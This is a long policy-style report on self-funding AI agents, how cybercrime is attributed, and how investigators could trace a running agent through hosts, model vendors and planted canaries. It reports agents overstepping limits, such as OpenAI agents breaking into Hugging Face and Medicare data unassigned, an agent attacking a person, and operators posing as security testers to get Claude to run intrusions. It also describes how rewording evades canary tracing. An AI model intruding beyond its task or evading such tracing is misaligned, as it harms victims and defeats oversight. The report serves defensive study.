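Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, which the company MiniMax reported for one of its models in certain configurations. Wen's agent had 42.17 USDC (a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar a unit) when Blockworks' *Thursday links* described it, enough to run for about 42 hours at that rate with no income. The surviving Spore.fun agent's $114,072 would have lasted 13 years at the same rate, or almost 16 months if the agent cost ten times as much to run. The last two estimates assume that the wallet's contents kept their value, which is a generous assumption for an agent funded by meme coins.

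Many abandoned agents probably stop quickly because they have no money of their own. In *Network Post-Mortem* (2026), an agent called thoth lists five agents from a small network and reports that it is the only one still running. It attributes the other shutdowns to the agents' dependence on operators to pay for their computers and model access. One agent's account of why others stopped is weak evidence, but it is plausible, because an agent with no balance and no income stops when somebody stops paying for it.

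The abandoned invoice agent has an income, so it lasts longer. Suppose it costs £6 a day to run and has £900 in its account in mid-June, when orders fall and its income drops to £2 a day. It is then losing £4 a day, so its money will last 225 days, until late January. If the dentist pays the false invoice, the £480 will keep it running for another 120 days. Even if the agent isn't trying to survive, the money from its fraud keeps it running and able to commit more, with no one there to notice.

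If an agent's income at least matches its costs, the formula gives no end date. Suppose the ownerless invoice agent earns £9 a day and spends £6. After a year it has saved £1,095, enough to run for six months without customers. An agent's savings matter as much as its average profit. An agent that makes the same profit but has only £6 in its wallet would run out of money after one day without orders.

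It is not clear how many agents can earn this much. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. That is slightly more than the $24 daily running cost, but the figure covers only one week and comes from a LinkedIn post.

### Remaining barriers and Ball's forecast

Qu and colleagues identify several obstacles to agents that support themselves for long periods. Small mistakes build up over a long job, and an agent that rewrites its own code may break something that used to work. Few tests measure whether an agent earns more than it spends. They also cite a 2025 result from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, in which even leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that result is a poor guide to what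 they could earn now. An agent also needs to be good at only one kind of work, as long as it pays for the agent's server.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks that self-sovereign agents are inevitable and will probably arrive soon. He distinguishes them from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were out of control but whose models stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have shut them down. The agents he expects would have copies of their models on many companies' machines and would pay for the computing themselves. Some might escape from an AI company. Others would be released deliberately, and Ball says he has met people, some quite wealthy, who intend to do this as performance art or because they believe that software can never be dangerous.

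Ball's best evidence is that some people plan to release such agents, since a few of these people would be enough to prove him right. The number of agents that would survive is much harder to predict. Ball regards the cost of computing as the only natural limit on their spread. He expects competition to push the price of ordinary online work down until it barely covers an agent's costs, and he thinks many agents would turn to crime because it sometimes pays better.

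He opposes banning all self-sovereign agents for the same reason. A ban would shut law-abiding agents out of legitimate work, and he fears it would push them towards crime. He would prefer to give each agent a permanent identity, so that companies could refuse to deal with lawbreaking agents and freeze their assets. This might work for an agent that does business openly, but one that already makes its money from false invoices would gain little by registering.

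## Attribution, and how well it works against cybercrime

To find who runs an unregistered agent, investigators have to work back from the harm to whoever is responsible. Police and security firms have done this with human criminals for decades. Their record is the best available evidence of how often attribution succeeds, although nearly all of it concerns people who carried out the crimes themselves to get money or secrets.

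### The attribution ladder

Attribution can involve up to four steps, which depend on different evidence and fail for different reasons.

| Step | Typical evidence | What often gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| From the act to a machine | Network addresses, server logs, software left behind | The machine belongs to another victim, or the logs have expired |
| From the machine to an account | Sign-up details, payments and logins at the host | A false name, or no account because the machine was hijacked |
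| From the account to a person | Reused usernames, working hours, language, informants, mistakes | A careful operator, or planted clues |
| From the person to an organisation | Workplace photographs, intercepted messages, choice of targets | Informal ties and official secrecy |

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes a hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The computer's records show traffic from an address in Arkansas. Investigators serve a legal order on the internet provider, which may be unable to identify the customer because it has deleted the relevant log or shares one address among many customers. If it can, it names Karen, an 84-year-old who did not carry out the attack. Her computer is a hop point, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Cyber Threats to Elections* defines as an intermediary machine, hijacked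 or bought, that disguises where an attack began. Software hidden on it contacts a machine in Greece, where a man called George typed the commands.

George belongs to a Russian crime group. Its leader is friends with an officer in Russia's security service, who complained over dinner about the San Francisco site but said nothing about hacking. Whether Russia is responsible is partly a legal and political question, so more log files would not settle it.

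Lin argues that how far an investigator should trace an attack depends on what the investigator wants to do. The dentist in Leeds needs to find only the server or the account behind it to get the invoices stopped, but needs to find a person or a company to sue. An agent usually has two accounts behind it, one at the host and one at the model vendor, and neither account holder necessarily chose the harmful act.

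### What investigators look for

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) draws on interviews with investigators and published cases. At the machine level, investigators collect network addresses and compare the software they find with known malicious programs. Attackers often reuse servers and code to save effort, which can link one break-in to another. A match is stronger evidence when the code is rare, and a match between two copies of a popular hacking tool means very little. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared modules that few people could have obtained.

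What investigators can learn also depends on how the attacker got the machine. A rented server leaves sign-up details and logs with a provider. A hijacked computer leads to its owner, someone like Karen. Hardware that the attacker owns and maintains may reveal the attacker's location.

People also leave traces in their working hours and payments. In 2014 the United States indicted five officers of China's army for hacking, and prosecutors pointed out that the officers' servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Payments can lead to a person, though less reliably than they once did. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* cites research on criminals who move cryptocurrency across several blockchains to defeat tracing, and on exchanges that check their customers' identities poorly.

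Investigators also identify criminals through their mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised the site under a username that he also used to ask for technical help, in a post that gave an email address containing his real name. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to turn on Tor before joining a chat system that the FBI had already compromised, which revealed his real network address. Police arrested both men. Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence in the cases they examined generally came from operators who made mistakes or did not consider what traces their methods would leave.

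States have further ways to attribute attacks. When foreign spies broke into American military and research networks in 1998, the evidence at first overwhelmed the FBI. The Defense Department joined the investigation early the next year, bringing intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which analysts checked for newly installed communications equipment. This wider search, most of which a private security firm could not have done, let investigators attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

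### One case that reached an organisation and one that did not

In June 2014 the security firm CrowdStrike published an investigation by one of its researchers, Nathaniel Hartley, that completed almost every stage of attribution. Hartley noticed that someone using the nickname "cpyy" was involved in a series of coordinated break-ins. Registration data connected the nickname to a man called Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's blogs and an online photo album with a folder labelled "office". The pictures showed military hats, portraits of Chen and several buildings. Hartley used these details to work out the exact location, which was the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in the Zhabei district of Shanghai.

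Hartley could identify Chen because Chen used the same nickname for work and in private life. Without it, Hartley would have had a set of related break-ins and no one to connect them to. Rid and Buchanan found the evidence convincing because several sources agreed, but staff at two other leading firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical about research into online personas.

Kaspersky had less evidence when it investigated Careto, a spying program that it exposed in February 2014. The program's servers were in Malaysia, Austria, the Czech Republic, Singapore, the United States and elsewhere, so their locations gave no clue to who made it. The language clues were more useful. Some of the web addresses imitated Spanish newspapers, the developers' machines had Spanish language settings, and the code contained slang that a non-native speaker would probably not use, including a contracted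 swear word in the name of an encryption key.

These clues point to a language that hundreds of millions of people speak, and a skilled outsider could have planted all of them. None led to a nickname, an account or a photo album. The operators dismantled the operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report, which left little time to find such a lead. Unlike Chen's unit, Careto's makers kept their names out of their work, though they may have been no better at programming.

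### Confidence levels and false flags

Since attribution is a matter of degree, investigators are supposed to state how sure they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises the official American guidance, which defines three levels of confidence. High confidence means investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that a party is responsible and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

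None of these levels is a percentage, and organisations define them differently. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, from the security company Sophos, also starts from the American intelligence scale, but defines high confidence by sound reasoning, consistent sources and few gaps. Two organisations that both report "high confidence" may therefore have applied different tests.

The Congressional Research Service also ranks the sources of a claim. A court's finding of guilt comes first, followed by an indictment, an official statement, a security firm's research, press reports that rely on unnamed officials, and finally conjecture, which includes a victim's accusation. The order is sensible for accusations, but it omits an operator's admission, which did more than any outside finding to settle the OpenAI cases.

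Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some official attributions gave technical evidence or stated how likely the conclusion was. American prosecutors have published more evidence through indictments. Keitner, in *Attribution by Indictment*, counted more than a dozen since 2014 that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea, including ten in 2018. Rid and Buchanan note that even the detailed charges against the five Chinese officers contained little forensic evidence, though they implied that prosecutors had it.

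A false flag is a clue planted to make someone else look responsible. Attackers can easily fake such clues as working hours and language settings. The Cipher Brief explains that their aim may be to make the public doubt the official account, so that a government finds it harder to respond. They can do this without fooling an intelligence service, which has other sources.

Agents will probably make false flags easier. A human team that wants to look Brazilian has to write convincing Portuguese and keep São Paulo office hours consistently for months, whereas an operator can tell an agent to do both in one line of instructions. Investigators should therefore give style and timing less weight for agents than for people, and give more weight to evidence that is harder to fake, such as a payment or a vendor's record of a session.

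### How often police identify a suspect

German police recorded 333,922 cybercrime cases in 2025 and divided them by where the suspect acted, according to the *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the annual report of the federal police (BKA).

| Where the suspect acted | Cases in 2025 | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|
| In Germany | 126,034 | 31.4% |
| Abroad or at an unknown place | 207,888 | 2.0% |
| All cases (calculated from the two rows above) | 333,922 | About 13% |

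A case counts as "cleared" when police know the legal identity of at least one suspect, even if no one is arrested or convicted, so the share of cases that end in an arrest must be lower than 13%. The rate of 31.4% probably overstates police success too, because a case counts as domestic only if the offender acted in Germany, and investigators who can establish that have already made some progress. The BKA adds that cybercrime goes unreported far more often than other crime.

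Technical limits only partly explain the low figure for foreign cases. The BKA says that legal obstacles and uncooperative foreign authorities can stop police from identifying a suspect even when the leads are promising.

Clearance rates also seem to be falling. In Saxony, Landeskriminalamt Sachsen's *Cybercrime* shows a drop from 54.8% in 2021 to 35.7% in 2025. Recorded cases rose by a third over those years, but that explains only part of the drop, because cleared cases also fell, from 1,822 to 1,575. Austria's federal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (2026), also reported more cases and a slightly lower clearance rate.

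Britain has no current figure to compare, because the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud and computer misuse while the police move to a new reporting system. For other crimes with a victim, such as theft and violence, 7.3% had led to a charge or summons by the end of the year, and police had closed 40.9% without identifying a suspect. Most ordinary crime goes unpunished too, so a low rate for cybercrime does not by itself show that computers make people untraceable. A shortage of specialist staff is one likely cause. Forbes Solicitors found that fraud and computer misuse offences had grown by 88% in five years, while the number of specialist police staff had grown by 31%, according to IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026).

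The FBI received more than a million cybercrime complaints in 2025, according to TechTarget. The latest official count of punishments covers much earlier years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) found that federal courts sentenced 525 people for crimes involving hacking between 2014 and 2021, or about 66 a year, with no clear trend. The ratio of sentences to complaints would be a poor measure of how often cybercrime is punished, because the years differ, many complaints concern scams that involve no hacking, one offender can produce thousands of complaints, and state courts sentence people as well.

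Counts of police operations are even less informative about the chance of being caught, because they leave out cases in which the authorities took no action. The Hacker News' *One view on the scattered fight against cybercrime* (2026) reports that arrests made up 29% of law enforcement actions, takedowns 17% and charges 14%.

### Suspects whom police can name but not arrest

Investigators can identify the person behind a cybercrime and still be unable to put them on trial. American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev in May 2024 with running LockBit, a group that took more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims by encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. He is apparently still in Russia. Prosecutors charged Maksim Yakubets in 2019 over the group Evil Corp, and he is thought to be in Moscow despite a $5 million reward. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China.

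Most of the people on TechTarget's list of recent convictions were lower-ranking criminals whom law enforcement could reach. Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated ransoms for several groups, was sentenced to eight and a half years in May 2026 after Georgia extradited him. Two other people received four years each for attacking American companies with ransomware while working in cybersecurity.

The share of named suspects who escape arrest is harder to estimate, because the public lists are not random samples. The Congressional Research Service lists 77 attacks and campaigns between 2012 and 2024 that the American government has publicly attributed, 44 of them to people working for foreign states, who will rarely face an American court. Ordinary fraudsters are less likely to have a government protecting them, but also less likely to attract an investigation of that quality.

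According to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*, German police combine prosecution with seizing money, disabling servers and publicly naming suspects to ruin their reputation among other criminals. Naming a suspect has some value even without an arrest, but only if there is a person who cares about being named.

### From human criminals to agents

The record on cybercrime is a good guide to how well attribution will work for AI agents only if the conditions that let investigators identify criminals also hold for agents. There are five main conditions.

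1. **The act leaves records on machines.** This holds. An agent sends its emails and opens its connections over the same networks as a person, and the same logs record them.
2. **Somebody obtained the machines.** This holds too, but it may not help. A rented server leads to an account, while an agent that runs an open-weight model on hijacked computers may have no account at either a host or a vendor. If an agent has run untended for a year, the logs from its launch may also be gone.
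3. **The offender keeps returning and eventually slips.** This is much weaker for agents. A human hacker logs in every day, and each login is a chance to forget Tor. The operator of an agent may need to connect only to set it up and to collect the money.
4. **The offender wants something.** Investigators use the target to guess the motive, and follow the money. An agent may choose a target for reasons that have little to do with its operator's wishes. An investigator who found an intruder in Australia's Medicare statistics would probably have suspected a spy or a blackmailer. OpenAI's agent was trying to answer a research question about skin medicines.
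5. **The harm justifies the expense.** Rid and Buchanan observe that an apparent lack of damage can end an inquiry before it has properly begun. This is a problem with human criminals as well, but an agent can cheaply do a little harm to a great many people, and each of them may have too small a loss to interest the police.

Grouping incidents by their technical traces partly remedies the fifth problem. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* treats this grouping as a form of attribution in its own right, which does not require a name. If 300 businesses each received a £480 invoice with the same wording from the same server, the police would have one case worth £144,000 instead of 300 small ones.

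Grouping agents by their behaviour alone is riskier. Many agents share a model and a program such as OpenClaw, so they may write and act alike even when different people run them. Popular hacking tools cause the same problem. Investigators might identify the model family from a distinctive turn of phrase and so learn which vendor to ask, but not which of its customers was responsible.

The table sets the traces of a human criminal beside those of an agent.

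| Trace | Human criminal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Often fit a time zone | Day and night, or any schedule the operator chooses |
| Language | Slang, errors, keyboard settings | Fluent in many languages; habits come mostly from the model |
| Skill | Can narrow the list of suspects | Comes mostly from the model, so it says little about the operator |
| Scale of effort | Suggests how many people took part | One operator can run hundreds of agents |
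| Spending | Withdrawals and purchases | Server and model bills; the operator may take nothing |
| Mistakes | Reused names, unprotected logins | Fewer by the operator; the agent makes its own |
| Instructions | Seldom written down in full | Prompts and files of standing instructions |
| Use of a model | Incidental, if any | Text, times and account in a vendor's logs, unless the operator runs the model privately |
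| Record of actions | Fragments | Often a transcript of nearly every step, if someone kept it |

In the past, the skill and scale of an attack have been important clues to who was behind it. Rid and Buchanan argue that Stuxnet needed so much expertise and testing that very few governments, and no private group, could have made it. They also suggest that repeated attacks on the same target may indicate a large organisation whose staff are not coordinating well. An investigator who applied that rule to the attack on Hugging Face might have suspected a large, disorganised hacking unit. The agents did come from a large company, but nobody there had assigned them the target.

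Language was already becoming a less useful clue before agents were common. Bad grammar used to give away many phishing emails, the fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords. TechTarget cites a 2026 industry report that found AI-generated elements in almost 86% of phishing emails.

The new traces could be better than the ones they replace, because an agent's prompt may contain a written statement of the plan, and a vendor's logs may show when a person last changed the prompt. But the victim's machines hold only the older kinds of evidence, such as network addresses and leftover software. An investigator depends on the vendor or the operator for the new traces, as Hugging Face did.

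### Operators who take no profit

Investigators can trace an attack's proceeds to the operator only if the attack made money. MJ Rathbun's operator does not seem to have earned anything from the attack on Scott Shambaugh, so there was no withdrawal to trace. Such an operator still leaves a trail when paying for the server and the model, signing up for accounts and logging in to check on the agent. But this trail is shorter, and much of it dates from the week the agent started.

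In the hidden version of the invoice agent example, the man with the false name withdraws the money every Friday, which gives him 52 chances a year to expose himself by using a bank account that can be traced to him or connecting from home. If he never logged in or collected the money, investigators might have only the original sign-up to trace, but he would have little reason to commit the fraud.

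An abandoned agent can be easy to attribute. The web designer ran an honest business and had no reason to hide, so her host probably has her real name and address. The police could identify her in a day, but the dentist would still have only her estate to deal with.

Publicity might help to distinguish a hidden operator from an absent one. Rid and Buchanan describe how spies react when a security firm exposes them. Careto's operators were gone within an hour, and a Chinese army unit stopped for 41 days after the firm Mandiant exposed it in 2013. If newspapers reported the false invoices and the agent kept sending them with the same wording from the same server, that would suggest nobody was watching. The test is far from conclusive, because a brazen operator could also carry on. One exposed Chinese operation moved its servers to Hong Kong and continued.

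### Is attribution slow, or does it depend on mistakes?

The evidence supports two views of attribution, with different implications for agents. One is that attribution works but takes a lot of time and money per case. Rid and Buchanan lean this way. They say investigators have long attributed attacks successfully, and that the quality of attribution depends on skill, resources and time, and on how good the adversary is. If they are right, the low clearance rates mostly reflect a shortage of investigators, and a government that cared enough about a harmful agent could usually find its operator.

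The other view is that attribution works mainly when criminals cash out or make mistakes. The same article provides evidence for this, since Silk Road's operator, Monsegur and Chen all gave themselves away. If so, more investigators would catch more careless people but few careful ones, and agents would make attribution harder by taking over the routine work in which people get careless.

It is hard to decide between these views using published cases. Firms publish the investigations that produced an answer, and intelligence agencies keep their best methods secret, so the public record probably overrepresents successes that came from luck rather than patient work. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that much of the most significant work remains classified. They also wrote before agents existed, and expected that adversaries would reliably keep making mistakes.

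The 1998 investigation is good evidence that money and persistence can make up for a lack of obvious mistakes by the attackers, at least when a superpower's military secrets are at stake. The view that attribution depends on mistakes fits ordinary crime better. German police, who cannot call on spies and aerial images, identify a suspect in about one case in eight.

Attribution would probably work better against agents that do more harm. If an agent shut down a hospital, intelligence services, model vendors and several police forces would investigate, and they would have a good chance of finding whoever launched it, if that person was still alive. The police would give the invoice agent's case a crime number and put it in a queue. If they ever caught the man behind it, it would most likely be because of something he did himself.

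## Tracing a running agent to a customer account

A running agent needs a computer and a model, and most operators rent both. To find the operator, investigators can follow a network address to the hosting company that rents out the machine, or ask model vendors which customer's account the agent is using. Outsiders have no routine way to trace an agent through its vendor, although vendors catch some misuse from their own records.

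### From a network address to a paying customer

Suppose the invoice agent scanned the dentist's website before sending the £480 invoice. The website's log then contains the network address of the agent's server. The email may be less useful, because its headers may show only the mail company that delivered it.

Public registers show which company holds each IP address. That company can look up who was using the address, but it needs the exact time, because hosts reassign addresses between customers. Sometimes several customers share an address at once. To tell them apart, the company also needs the source port, a number attached to each connection. Many websites don't record source ports.

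The next step is the host's customer record. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*, which reproduces the European Union's rules on electronic evidence, lists what this record can include: the customer's name, date of birth, postal address, phone number, email address and payment details, how long the service has run, and technical data from the day the customer signed up. Unless the host checks identities, an operator can lie about most of these. A payment card is harder to invent because a bank issued it and usually knows who holds it.

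The invoice provides a second payment trail because it shows where the dentist should send the money. If that is a British bank account, police can ask the bank who owns it, without needing help from the host or another country. This may be the quickest way to find the man with the false name.

### Where the trail breaks

A host's customer may be a reseller, a company that rents servers in bulk and rents them out to others. The host can then identify only the reseller, and investigators have to repeat the request there. A proxy causes a similar problem because it passes on someone else's traffic, so the victim's log shows the proxy's address. Some proxies use household connections, so the address may lead to someone like Karen, the innocent 84-year-old in Lin's example.

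Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of using Claude's answers to train its own models. The accounts used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, so their network addresses, contact details and payment records were poor evidence of who was behind them. Anthropic could still attribute the accounts because it looked for patterns across all of them. Investigators have much less to compare when a person runs one agent from one account.

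Companies also delete their logs after different lengths of time. If a host deleted its connection logs after 30 days, the relevant ones would have been gone when Services Australia heard about the access to its Medicare service, 83 days after it happened.

### Getting records from another country

More than half of criminal investigations now involve a request for electronic evidence held abroad, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*. Traditionally, one government asks another for help under a treaty, and the second government gets the records from the company. This can take so long that the logs expire before the request is processed.

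The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, lets members ask one another to preserve and hand over computer data. It gained its 82nd member in 2026 (CADE, *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime*, 2026). A newer agreement, the Second Additional Protocol, would let police ask a foreign company directly for a customer's details. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe, which oversees both treaties, lists 52 signatories but only four ratifications, the latest by Costa Rica in April 2026.

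Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one EU member state have been able to order a company in another to produce or preserve data without first going through that country's government. The conditions for an order depend on the kind of data. The rules apply everywhere in the EU except Denmark, according to Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026). They cover companies based outside the EU that have a substantial connection to it, such as a significant number of users there.

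| Data | Example for the invoice agent | Who must issue or approve the order | Offences covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | Name and billing details of the person renting the server | Prosecutor or judge | Any |
| Data used only to identify a user | The address and time of a login to the host's website | Prosecutor or judge | Any |
| Traffic data | When the server contacted the mail company | Judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and listed ones such as hacking |
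| Content | The agent's instructions and saved transcripts | Judge | The same as for traffic data |

A company normally has 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30, while they prepare a request. Member states must be able to fine a company up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover if it doesn't comply.

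British police can't issue these orders because Britain has left the EU. But suppose the invoice agent also bills a bakery in Lyon and runs on a German host's server. A French prosecutor orders the host to provide its customer's details, and up to 10 days later the host replies that the customer is a reseller in Cyprus. A second order, to the reseller, takes up to 10 more days and produces a false name and a card number. The rules exclude financial services, so the prosecutor needs a different legal procedure to ask the bank who holds the card.

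A preservation order helps only with companies that investigators already know about. On the first day, the prosecutor could have ordered the German host to keep its logs, but not the Cypriot reseller, whose role was still unknown. Each extra company that investigators have to trace leaves more time for the next company's logs to expire.

Authorities can issue an order for an agent's files even if its operator is unknown. They normally send the order to the company that controls the data, but can send it directly to a host that only stores the data if reasonable efforts have failed to identify who controls it.

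The new system is not fully working yet. Each company has to name a representative in the EU to receive orders, and this depends on national laws that many countries were late to pass. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission opens infringement procedures against Member States* (2026) lists 22 countries that received formal warnings, including Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. In *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework*, Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026) warned in June that authorities might not know where to send an order. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that significant gaps remained on the day the rules took effect.

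Authorities can use the orders only in criminal cases, so the bakery could not use one to find somebody to sue. The orders also may not cover every model vendor. They clearly cover a company that rents out servers, because storing customers' data is a defining part of its service. A vendor that receives text, returns an answer and keeps a log for its own purposes could argue that storage is incidental to its service.

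### Asking the vendor to search for a canary

The route through the vendor avoids the server altogether. It works because an agent has to send what it reads to its model. If investigators control something the agent reads, they can plant a canary there and ask vendors whose account sent it to a model. Chocron and colleagues developed this idea into a procedure with four steps:

1. **Inject the canary.** With the dentist's permission, a police officer replies to the invoice and writes, "I can't find this job. Is it the one under reference RMA-7T4Q19?"
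2. **Note the time.** The officer sends the email at 14:05 and chooses a search window of 14:00 to 14:20, in case the agent doesn't open it at once.
3. **Search the window.** Each participating vendor searches the sessions that were active in those 20 minutes. The officer never sees other customers' text.
4. **Return the matches.** The vendor produces a list of matching sessions, ranked by how well they match, with the account behind each one. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or give the details to the police if the law allows.

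Only an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, could request a trace, and the vendor would record each request. Otherwise a stalker could use the procedure to identify the person behind a harmless agent.

The first step is easy if the agent answers messages. If it doesn't, investigators have to predict where it will go next and plant the canary there, perhaps in a file that alerts them when something opens it. If they predict wrongly, they miss the agent but don't cast suspicion on anyone else.

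### Exact text and meaning

The reference number in the dentist's email is an exact-text canary, which Chocron and colleagues call "lexical". The vendor searches its logs for the same characters. A random code is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session, so a single match is strong evidence.

In tests by Chocron and colleagues, the vendor's search reliably found codes that had reached the model. Ordinary software sometimes removed codes before that point. Many agents strip a web page down to its main text or summarise a long conversation before the model reads it, and a voice agent may mishear a spoken code. When another model extracted the text from a web page, codes placed in the visible text still reached the model more than 60% of the time.

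An exact code fails if the operator's software rewords everything before the model sees it. Chocron and colleagues therefore designed a second kind of canary, carried by meaning or style. A message might come from an anxious customer or keep returning to one topic. These properties can survive rewording. The vendor detects them with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise each one.

One such property identifies nobody, because plenty of customers are anxious. The investigators therefore use a combination. They start with a list of *n* properties that are all fairly common in ordinary messages, secretly choose *k* of them at random, and write a message that has all *k*. The vendor reports a match when it finds at least *m* of the *k* in a session:

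match if |P ∩ K| ≥ m

Here K is the secret set, P is the set of properties the classifier finds in the session, and the vertical bars mean the number of properties in both. The conversation tests used a list of 30 properties. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of them, so an operator who knows the whole list still doesn't know which five to look for. If *m* is three, the vendor can miss two of the five and still find the session.

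A higher *m* produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. In the web tests, raising *m* from four to five cut false matches from 10.6% to 2.0%, and the share of marked pages that the vendor recovered fell from 96.9% to 86.3%.

### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they used a model to write 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges on everyday subjects, then rewrote some of the user's messages to include the canaries. For the web, they marked pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, as if an agent were collecting them. For cybersecurity, they built an agent and gave it 15 hacking exercises, with canaries in the web pages it had to read.

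The table gives the results with five secret properties. A false match is an unmarked session that the vendor's search wrongly picks out.

| Setting | m | Recovered, text unchanged | Recovered after general rewording | Recovered after informed rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

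In "informed rewriting", the operator's software knew the full list of properties but not the secret choice. This made little difference on web pages, which tend to repeat the same property in their headings, menus and main text, but it caused the search to fail in four out of five conversations.

However, evasion degrades the messages an agent reads. In a separate conversation test with nine properties, the vendor still recovered 84.7% of sessions after informed rewriting. The rewritten messages were about twice as long and had lost 27% of their numbers and 28% of their names, so an agent relying on them would handle invoices badly.

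These results are promising, but they probably overstate how well the method would work on a vendor's real logs. A model wrote all the conversations, and those of real customers are likely to be more varied. In the web and cybersecurity tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones. Chocron and colleagues did not compare examples of equal length, so the classifier may have done well partly because it had more text. The false-match rate for cybersecurity comes from only 150 sessions, so one extra match would add about 0.7 percentage points.

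### Why most matches can be innocent

Even a low rate of false matches can implicate many innocent customers, because a vendor may have thousands of sessions running at once. Chocron and colleagues also report a stricter setting for conversations, which requires at least six of nine properties to match. It recovered 79% of marked sessions and wrongly matched 0.2% of unmarked ones.

Suppose 10,000 sessions were active in the search window and one of them belongs to the invoice agent. The expected number of innocent matches is:

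9,999 × 0.002 ≈ 20

The vendor would therefore return about 20 unrelated sessions, plus the right one if the search found it. The search would miss the right session about one time in five. When it found it, a session picked at random from the list would have about a 1 in 21 chance of being the right one. In the web setting in the table, where 10.6% of unmarked sessions matched, the vendor would return more than 1,000 unrelated sessions.

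The officer also doesn't know which vendor the agent uses. If ten vendors each searched 10,000 sessions at the stricter setting, they would find about 200 false matches between them.

A second search helps a great deal. The officer sends another email with a new secret set of properties, and the vendor looks for sessions that match both times. The expected number of innocent matches falls to:

20 × 0.002 = 0.04

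The chance of finding the responsible session twice is 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%. A session that matched both times would probably be the right one.

This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, so an innocent session that matched once is no more likely than any other to match again. That may be false. For example, a hospital's support agent might talk to anxious people all day and match whenever anxiety is one of the properties. If innocent sessions that matched once had a 10% chance of matching again, two of the 20 would remain on average, instead of 0.04.

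If the vendor compares accounts instead of individual sessions, large customers are more likely to be matched falsely. A company with 500 innocent conversations in each window has about a 63% chance of at least one false match in any one search, and a 40% chance of at least one in both searches. The vendor would need to check that the same conversation had matched twice, or allow for the size of the account.

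An exact code largely avoids these difficulties, so investigators should try one first. It would probably work on the abandoned invoice agent and on the one that left the web-design firm's control, because nobody in either case is trying to disguise what the agent reads. The man with the false name might not have disguised it either. Canaries carried by meaning are for operators who have taken precautions, and a match from such a canary is better treated as a reason to investigate an account than to close it.

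### Agents with no vendor account

The method works only if the agent gets its model from a vendor that keeps logs linked to customers. An open-weight model qualifies if a company such as Fireworks AI serves it. If the operator downloads the model and runs it on their own machines, no vendor has a log to search, and Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. The same is true of an agent that runs its model on hijacked machines. The Hugging Face intrusion also had no customer account to find, because OpenAI was running its own models.

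Chocron and colleagues argue that the method would still cover many harmful agents, because criminals, like everyone else, use commercial models for being capable and easy to set up. Recent cases support this. But open-weight models are only months behind the best commercial ones, and an agent that sends false invoices does not need the best model. If vendors became good at tracing agents, more of the people who expected a search would probably run their own models, and vendors would mainly catch careless or honest users.

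### When the vendor finds the misuse first

A vendor can also start from its own logs, before any victim complains. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and used Claude to break into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, after the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences.

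The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, worked out how far the operation extended, and notified the authorities and some of the victims. Anthropic could see the same customers attacking many organisations, while investigators starting from a victim's network would have seen only one intrusion.

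Anthropic attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Its report explains in detail how the attacks worked but doesn't give the evidence for that attribution, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is. The company also acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude, so it would have missed anything the group did with another company's model.

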